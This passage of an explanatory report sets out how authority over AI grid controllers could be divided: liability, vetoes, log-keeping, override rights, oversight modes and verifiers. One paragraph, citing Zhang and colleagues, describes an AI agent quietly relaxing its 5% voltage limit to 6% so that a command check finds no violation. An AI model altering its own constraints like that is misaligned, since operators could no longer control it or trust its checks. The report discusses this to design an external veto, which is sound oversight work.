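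Someone who overrides the controller takes responsibility for the new action, but a court would still ask what the model would have done otherwise. If an operator lowers the battery's output by hand and the voltage jumps, the operator's employer has a good defence if the model was about to lower the output too. A utility that carries out a coordinator's order also has a reasonable defence, because it had to obey, but that defence is weaker if the utility had a valid ground to refuse and didn't raise it. For example, a utility that follows an order to discharge a battery above the manufacturer's temperature limit while a technician is inside the building cannot expect the order to excuse it.

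### Does a veto create a duty to use it?

Under NERC's rules, the reliability coordinator must review each remedial action scheme and act to protect its area, and it can be penalized for neglecting either duty. But it owes these duties to the regulator, and the Federal Power Act does not expressly let a factory sue the coordinator for breaking a reliability standard.

American common law starts from the opposite position, that a person generally has no duty to prevent harm by someone else, even when prevention would be easy. An important exception covers those who undertake to protect others. A party that agrees to inspect equipment and does so carelessly may be liable if this increases the danger or if others relied on the inspection. A right to refuse would probably not create such a duty on its own, but a promise to test every new version of a model might.

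In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court applied the exception to an insurer, holding it liable for careless inspections of a construction hoist that fell and killed several workers. Illinois and other states later passed laws protecting insurers that inspect, because they feared insurers would otherwise stop inspecting. An insurer of the example controller faces the same choice, since excluding the learned model from coverage may be legally safer than examining it.

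Where a duty exists, courts do not expect the veto holder to refuse everything risky. A common test, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, treats a party as careless if it failed to take a precaution that cost less than the harm it could expect to prevent. The same comparison applies in a disputed emergency. If the coordinator sees a 2% chance that a new version will cause $10 million of damage, the expected loss is $200,000. The coordinator should refuse if a month's delay would cost the utility $50,000. If the chance were 0.2%, the expected loss would be $20,000, less than the cost of delay, so the coordinator should not refuse.

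An approver that must pay for accidents but not for delays, however, will refuse too often, and one that is liable for neither has little financial reason to study the proposal. Grid tariffs mostly shield coordinators from both kinds of liability. NERC's audits are then the main pressure on coordinators to use the veto carefully, but auditors can confirm that a review took place more easily than they can confirm that it was done well.

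### The records needed to assign responsibility

The panel could not fully explain the blackout, even though the equipment ran on fixed logic. It could not find out why some units had tripped because fault records were missing, according to an extract in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). Digital Substation adds that there were too few high-speed measuring devices to reconstruct the oscillations completely. The panel wants companies to be able to hand over standard data within 24 hours, under permanent rules that avoid legal negotiations after each incident.

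A learned controller needs more records than a relay, because nobody can read its decision off its settings.

| Record | Question it answers | Who should hold a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What did the model know? | Utility and vendor |
| Exact model version | Would it make the same choice again? | Vendor and an independent custodian |
| Limits in force | Did fixed logic permit the command? | Utility and coordinator |
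| Orders and refusals | Who asked for what, and on what ground did anyone refuse? | Both parties to the call |
| Overrides | When did a person take over? | Utility and coordinator |
| Approvals, with the evidence behind them | What did each approver know? | Each approver |

All these records depend on accurate clocks. In Rouco's timeline, the trips at Badajoz and Seville are 1.3 seconds apart. If one plant's clock were two seconds wrong, the later trip could appear to have caused the earlier one. Under NERC's standard for disturbance recorders, clocks must be accurate to two milliseconds, but owners only have to keep the data retrievable for ten days.

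Storage is cheap enough to keep far more data. If the example controller issues 17,280 commands a day and each depends on 2,000 readings of eight bytes, the inputs amount to about 276 MB a day, or 100 GB a year, which would fit on an ordinary laptop.

It is harder to decide how long companies should keep the logs. The EU's AI Act requires them to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. For the blackout, that minimum would have ended in late October 2025. The CNMC opened its first penalty cases in April 2026, and Repsol sued about a year after the minimum would have ended. Companies normally have to preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, so few would delete the logs of a national blackout. But they might well delete the logs of a controller that had been slowly damaging a customer's motors, because nobody would have complained yet. Keeping logs for as long as the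 law allows people to sue would prevent this.

No party should hold the only copy of the logs, because a utility or vendor that expects to lose a case has a reason to get rid of them. One inexpensive safeguard is to send the coordinator a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The coordinator could later prove whether a log was genuine without having to store or read it. Courts can also add pressure, since under the EU's new product liability rules a judge may presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence.

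There is little evidence on how well utilities keep such records now. The summary of Wilden's October 2026 article reports that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's actions, but it cites only "one expert" and no survey or audit. The claim is plausible, because the panel had trouble with ordinary fault recorders. New York's commission could test it by choosing one past decision from each AI system in its utilities' inventories and asking the company to replay it.

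## What divisions of authority have been proposed for AI controllers?

The powers described so far mostly belong to organisations that own, run, insure or regulate the grid. Some researchers want to give powers to cities and residents as well, or to software that checks every command against agreed rules. These proposals are still designs, and the evidence for them comes from simulations and worked examples.

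### A right to override

In *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, Mushkani (2025) proposes a three-level scheme for cities and residents to interrupt the automatic systems that run buildings, local power networks and traffic signals. Existing standards cover how to stop a machine safely, but Mushkani finds that they rarely specify who outside the operating company may stop it, or on what evidence.

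| Who can pause the system | Ground | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | Immediate danger to people or equipment | 4 hours |
| Designated city official | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service crosses an agreed threshold | 72 hours |
| Civic board with community members | Serious, lasting or systemic harm | 30 days |

Any resident can request a pause but cannot impose one. Only the official or the board can grant a request for either of the two longer pauses. The engineer can act before all the evidence is in if immediate harm is plausible.

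At every level, the system must switch to a fallback state that engineers have already tested. In the electricity fallback, dispatch runs without machine learning, power cuts rotate among customers, and the lines that serve clinics and lifts are exempt. The city must also publish a notice, a log and a later report.

Mushkani does not explain how these powers fit into the grid's chain of command. If a city paused a battery's controller during a shortage, the reliability coordinator could still order the owner to discharge the battery, and the owner would have to comply unless it had a permitted reason to refuse. The pause would work only if the fallback could also discharge the battery as ordered.

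The proposal also leaves open whether a body can renew its pause and who pays for a mistaken one. If all three bodies used their full pauses one after another, the system would be off for about 33 days. The example controller earns $4,000 a day more than its fallback, so the pauses would cost the utility about $133,000. Mushkani acknowledges that a real scheme would have to guard against strategic overrides.

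### The load-shedding simulation

Mushkani tested the idea on a simulated day with too little electricity. The simulation had two groups, protected customers with medical or accessibility needs and everyone else. Its measure of fairness is the disparity ratio:

D = (protected group's unserved energy / its demand) ÷ (others' unserved energy / their demand)

A ratio of 1 means both groups lost the same share of the electricity they wanted. The override takes effect when the ratio passes 1.2 or when lines serving protected customers approach a minimum level of service.

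| | Without the override | With the override |
|---|---|---|
| Total unserved energy | 76.51 MWh | 76.51 MWh |
| Protected customers' share | 49.72 MWh | 14.22 MWh |
| Other customers' share | 26.78 MWh | 62.29 MWh |
| Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |

These figures imply that the protected group accounted for about a quarter of demand, but without the override it bore 65% of the shortage. If the shortage had been split in proportion to demand, the group would have lost about 19 MWh. With the override it lost only 14.22 MWh, or 31% less per unit of demand than other customers, so the override reversed the advantage. That may be the right outcome for people who depend on medical equipment, but other customers' losses more than doubled, and the rule does not limit how far protected customers' losses can fall relative to theirs.

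The result depends heavily on how Mushkani built the simulation. The original controller minimised a weighted objective that disadvantaged the protected group, and the fallback contained a fairness cap. Mushkani proves that the ratio cannot exceed the cap while the fallback is running, but the proof only adds up a limit that the fallback already enforces at every step. The simulation therefore confirms that the fallback enforces its cap. Because all the data are synthetic, it provides no evidence that real controllers are this unfair. On a real network, a clinic may also share a line with hundreds of homes, so the utility cannot always spare one without the other.

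The simulation did not test the division of authority either. Software triggered the override, so no official weighed evidence and no board met. An evening's shortage would probably end before a board could act. The utility could have achieved the same fairness by putting the same cap in the original controller, without giving anyone a new power.

Mushkani's simulation of a community centre better supports human intervention. In the simulation, the heating system turned itself down at 8 p.m., although older people were in the building until 10. Staff told the system that the building was occupied, which spared the older people two uncomfortable hours and raised the day's energy use by about 1%. An override is most useful when, as here, staff have information the controller lacks.

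### Matching oversight to the task

Sharma and Pursiainen propose "bounded autonomy", which has four modes of human oversight. The mode depends on how fast a task is and how much damage a mistake could do.

| Mode | The human's role | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | None in routine operation | Balancing within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Supervises and can take over | Steady operation, predicting maintenance |
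| Human in the loop | Must approve an action before it happens | Restoring service, reconfiguring the network |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery |

A person on the loop can override the controller, while a person in the loop can veto its actions before they take effect. One installation can use several modes at once. In the example controller, the inverters' fixed frequency rule would run without a person, the learned model would run under supervision, and a person would have to approve reconnecting equipment after a blackout.

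Sharma and Pursiainen do not specify which organisation the human works for. At the example battery, the human could be the utility's night operator or someone at the reliability coordinator, and these two may want different things. Sharma and Pursiainen's modes help in designing a control room but do not settle a dispute between two control rooms.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, are more exact about how a system would gain autonomy. They consider AI agents that choose which calculations to run, use other software and remember earlier sessions. They define six levels, from no AI to a supervised agent with wide authority. Engineers would set an agent's level much as they set a protection relay, and would test the agent again whenever its memory or tools changed. To move up a level, an agent would need evidence that it performs well in rare conditions, because thousands of hours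 of normal operation reveal little about how it would perform in an emergency.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a failure that an ordinary check on commands might miss. Suppose an agent has to deliver 150 MW while keeping voltage within 5% of nominal, but no solution does both. The agent could relax the voltage limit to 6% and find a solution. If the checking software then used the relaxed limit, it would find no violation, even though nobody had authorized the agent to change the limit. Zhang and colleagues would therefore put a veto outside the agent and apply it to the agent's formulation of the problem rather than the commands that follow. The example controller's fixed logic gives similar protection for voltage because the learned model cannot change the 5% limit.

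Zhang and colleagues also argue that utilities cannot usefully adopt only part of such an agent, because each function depends on the others. They base this on the structure of the work and have not tested it. If they are right, splitting the agent's work among different forms of oversight would be harder than Sharma and Pursiainen suggest. But utilities already use AI for single steps, such as matching outage reports with grid data, so partial adoption has some value.

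### Handing control back in time

Supervision works only if the supervisor can take over quickly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls for systems that fall back to lower levels of automation after a fault, when people need the most detailed control. This makes the operator's job hardest just after something has gone wrong. Sharma and Pursiainen add that a constant stream of alerts can overload operators and delay their response.

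*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition with 100 participants, whose AI agents ran a simulated grid and could raise an alarm when they had low confidence in their next action. If the grid later failed, an alarm raised 35 minutes beforehand earned the most points. An alarm earned nothing if it came more than an hour before the failure, or in the last 10 minutes, when an operator would not have had time to study the problem.

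The organisers also gave the imaginary operator a limited attention budget. It held at most three units and recovered 1.5 a day, and each alarm used one. An agent that raised three alarms in a row would have to wait 16 hours before raising another. The limit discouraged constant warnings, but the organisers chose the figures without measuring real operators.

If 35 minutes is roughly right, a person cannot be the first safeguard at the example battery, because the battery can go from full charging to full discharging in 20 minutes even with the cap of 20 MW a minute. Fixed logic should first move the equipment to its fallback state, which gives the operator time to work out what went wrong.

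Keeping operators in practice is another difficulty. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports that operators can be slower or less accurate after automation fails than if they had been working without it. It cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at taking over. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose regular drills in which the utility removes the agent and measures whether staff can do its work in the time available. A utility that failed the drill would lose the right to run the agent at the highest levels.

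The guidance on AI in industrial control led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) also warns about lost manual skills. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. A strict reading of the first recommendation would rule out the example controller, because nobody can approve 17,280 commands a day. The second is easier to follow, because the utility can program the thresholds into its fixed logic.

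### A verifier that applies agreed rules

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) considers buildings where the owner, the tenants and the grid each have their own AI agent. A separate verifier would check every proposed command against agreed rules, using a model of the building that sensors keep up to date. A command that failed the check would never reach the equipment.

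The rules come in two tiers. The parties can change ordinary rules, such as the normal temperature range, by recorded consent. Entrenched rules protect people outside the negotiation, and changing one requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a human signature.

Ghoroghi illustrates this with an invented office building on a summer afternoon. At 1:20 p.m. the grid's agent asks the building to cut its demand by 120 kW from 2 to 4 p.m. The tenants' agent agrees to let the temperature reach 27°C, and an entrenched rule forbids anything above 28°C. The building's agent proposes to cut cooling enough to save 150 kW, because a larger cut earns more money.

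The verifier predicts a peak of 27.5°C, with a margin of error of 1.2 degrees. It applies the full margin to entrenched rules, and refuses because the temperature could reach 28.7°C. The building's agent then proposes to cool the rooms beforehand and save only 120 kW. This lowers the predicted peak to 26.7°C, or 27.9°C with the margin, and the verifier accepts. The exchange takes 47 seconds.

The outcome depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 1.4 degrees, the verifier would have rejected the second plan too, and Ghoroghi notes that real margins are often larger than 1.2 degrees. A verifier with a large margin could therefore block much of the flexibility that the parties want to trade.

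The example controller's fixed logic is already a simple verifier, but the utility owns it. Ghoroghi's proposed verifier would be independent of all the agents, and anyone whose command it blocked could appeal to human adjudicators. After a refusal, the building would keep running on a tested fallback schedule. Ghoroghi leaves open what happens when a heatwave and a broken chiller mean that no option, including the fallback, obeys every entrenched rule.

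### Who pays for a wrong block?

A verifier's mistake is harder to detect when it blocks a safe command than when it permits a harmful one, because meters can record only the effects of commands that run. Ghoroghi suggests judging an appeal by rerunning the blocked plan on a more detailed model with that day's actual weather, and by checking how accurate the verifier was in other cases close to the limit.

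If the appeal succeeds, someone has to compensate the losing party, which may owe the grid a penalty for failing to deliver. Ghoroghi lists the building's owner, the company that maintains the model, the agents' vendors and a pool funded by levies on the agents as possible payers, but does not choose among them.

Who pays for mistakes affects how the verifier behaves. A maintainer that pays only for wrong blocks has a reason to set the margin too low, and one that pays only for harm has a reason to set it too high. A pool protects everyone from a ruinous bill, since a $10,000 mistake costs each agent only $100 if 100 agents pay equally. But then the maintainer pays nothing and has little financial reason to improve the model. It would be better for the pool to pay most of the compensation and the maintainer to pay a fixed share for both kinds of mistake.

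Ghoroghi points out that money is a poor remedy for some harms. A company can wait for compensation, but an occupant in an overheated room suffers at once and may be unable to leave. This is a good reason to apply the wider margin to rules that protect people and the narrower one to commercial agreements.

### Public-private contracts and checks among societal actors

Khanna proposes modernising the US grid with AI agents through partnerships between local governments and private companies. The contracts would require companies to log everything the agents do, let outsiders audit them, and use open standards so that a city could change vendors. Cities would also hire their own technical staff to oversee the systems.

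These terms give the public a right to audit, but Khanna gives no one a veto or the power to stop an agent. The plan could concentrate power, because the private partner in such a contract owns the project. If one company owned the example battery and supplied its software, it could raise the cap through an update without anyone else's consent. Open standards would later make it easier to replace that company.

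*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances among the people, the state, companies and AI systems, which it treats as a fourth "societal actor". Most of the framework concerns how power shifts among the four, but the paper also suggests some specific powers and limits. Local communities could veto an AI system's deployment, people could override the system in high-stakes uses, its authority would expire unless renewed, and independent bodies could subpoena evidence.

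They don't apply these powers to a particular grid controller, and a local veto would work very differently from one controller to another. For the example battery, one town might have to agree. For a shared controller that covered 40 towns, each with a 95% chance of agreeing independently, the chance that all would agree is only

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

For critical infrastructure, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues favour combining central coordination with local operating authority, but do not say which would prevail in a conflict. They also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. Expiry dates could lead to this too. If a regulator missed a renewal date, a controller would have to stop even if it worked well.

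### A division of authority for the example controller

The table below illustrates a possible division of authority rather than current law. NERC's rules already govern the coordinator's real-time instructions. But most of the other entries would need contracts, conditions of approval or new rules, because no US rule now requires the coordinator to approve an ordinary learned controller.

| Power | Who decides | Who can veto | Who reviews | Deadline | If nobody answers |
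|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Utility and coordinator together | Either of them | Planner, insurer and city | 4 months | The fallback stays in use |
| Limits | Utility and coordinator together | Either of them | Insurer and vendor | 60 days | The old limits stay |
| Updates within the limits | Utility | Nobody else | Coordinator and insurer | 14 days for comments | The utility may install the update |
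| Real-time override | Utility's operator, who must follow the coordinator's instructions | Utility, on the grounds NERC permits | NERC, afterwards | 5 minutes | Fixed limits still apply, and the coordinator finds power elsewhere |
| Stopping | Utility or coordinator alone, and the utility must stop the model if the vendor reports a fault | Nobody | Insurer and regulator, afterwards | 5 minutes, or 1 hour after a vendor's warning | Fixed logic switches to the fallback |
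| Restarting | Utility, once an expert clears the model or a corrected version passes agreed tests | Coordinator, if it ordered the stop | Vendor and insurer | 45 days | The model stays off |
| Audit | State utility commission | Nobody | Coordinator and insurer | Yearly, with logs due in 24 hours | Missing logs count against whoever should have kept them |

The approval period matches NERC's default for remedial action schemes. The arrangement works only if updates cannot change the limits. The insurer has no veto in the table, but it could still gain one if a bank requires insurance.

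Stopping the model does not cancel an order from the coordinator, so an operator would then carry out the order by hand.

The coordinator's lack of a veto over updates is one of the two most disputable entries. The coordinator has no veto because approval covers the limits rather than each model, which spares the utility a new review every three months. But a new version may stay within the limits and still do nothing in an emergency, or charge and discharge at the same time as the same vendor's other batteries.

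The best alternative is to let the coordinator veto an update within the same 14 days, and to treat its silence as consent. Suppose one version in 50 has a harmful fault that the utility misses, and the coordinator would catch half of these. Suppose it would also wrongly refuse one good version in ten, and each refusal would cost the utility $90,000 while it waited three months for the next version. The veto is worthwhile if the average harm H from a fault satisfies

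0.02 × 0.5 × H > 0.98 × 0.1 × $90,000

or when H is above about $900,000. For one battery with well-chosen limits, the harm to the grid may be smaller than that. If ten large batteries run the same model, it could be much greater, and the coordinator should have the veto.

The other disputable entry keeps the model off if nobody answers a request to restart it. This gives the vendor a reason to fix a fault, but it also lets a party block the model by doing nothing. If the vendor went bankrupt after reporting a fault and nobody paid for an expert, the model might never run again.

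The best alternative borrows the expiry dates from Mushkani's proposal. A stop would lapse after 72 hours unless whoever ordered or prompted it had produced evidence of a fault. If the expert would otherwise take 45 days, restarting after three days saves 42 days at $4,000 each, or $168,000. If a real fault would do $50 million of damage, the early restart is worthwhile only when the probability of a fault is below

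$168,000 / $50 million ≈ 0.3%

A vendor that has seen the same model fail elsewhere usually has good reason to put the probability higher than that. The model should then stay off, even if the paperwork is late. The 72-hour limit is the better rule when the stop was based only on an alarm that engineers have since traced to a broken sensor.
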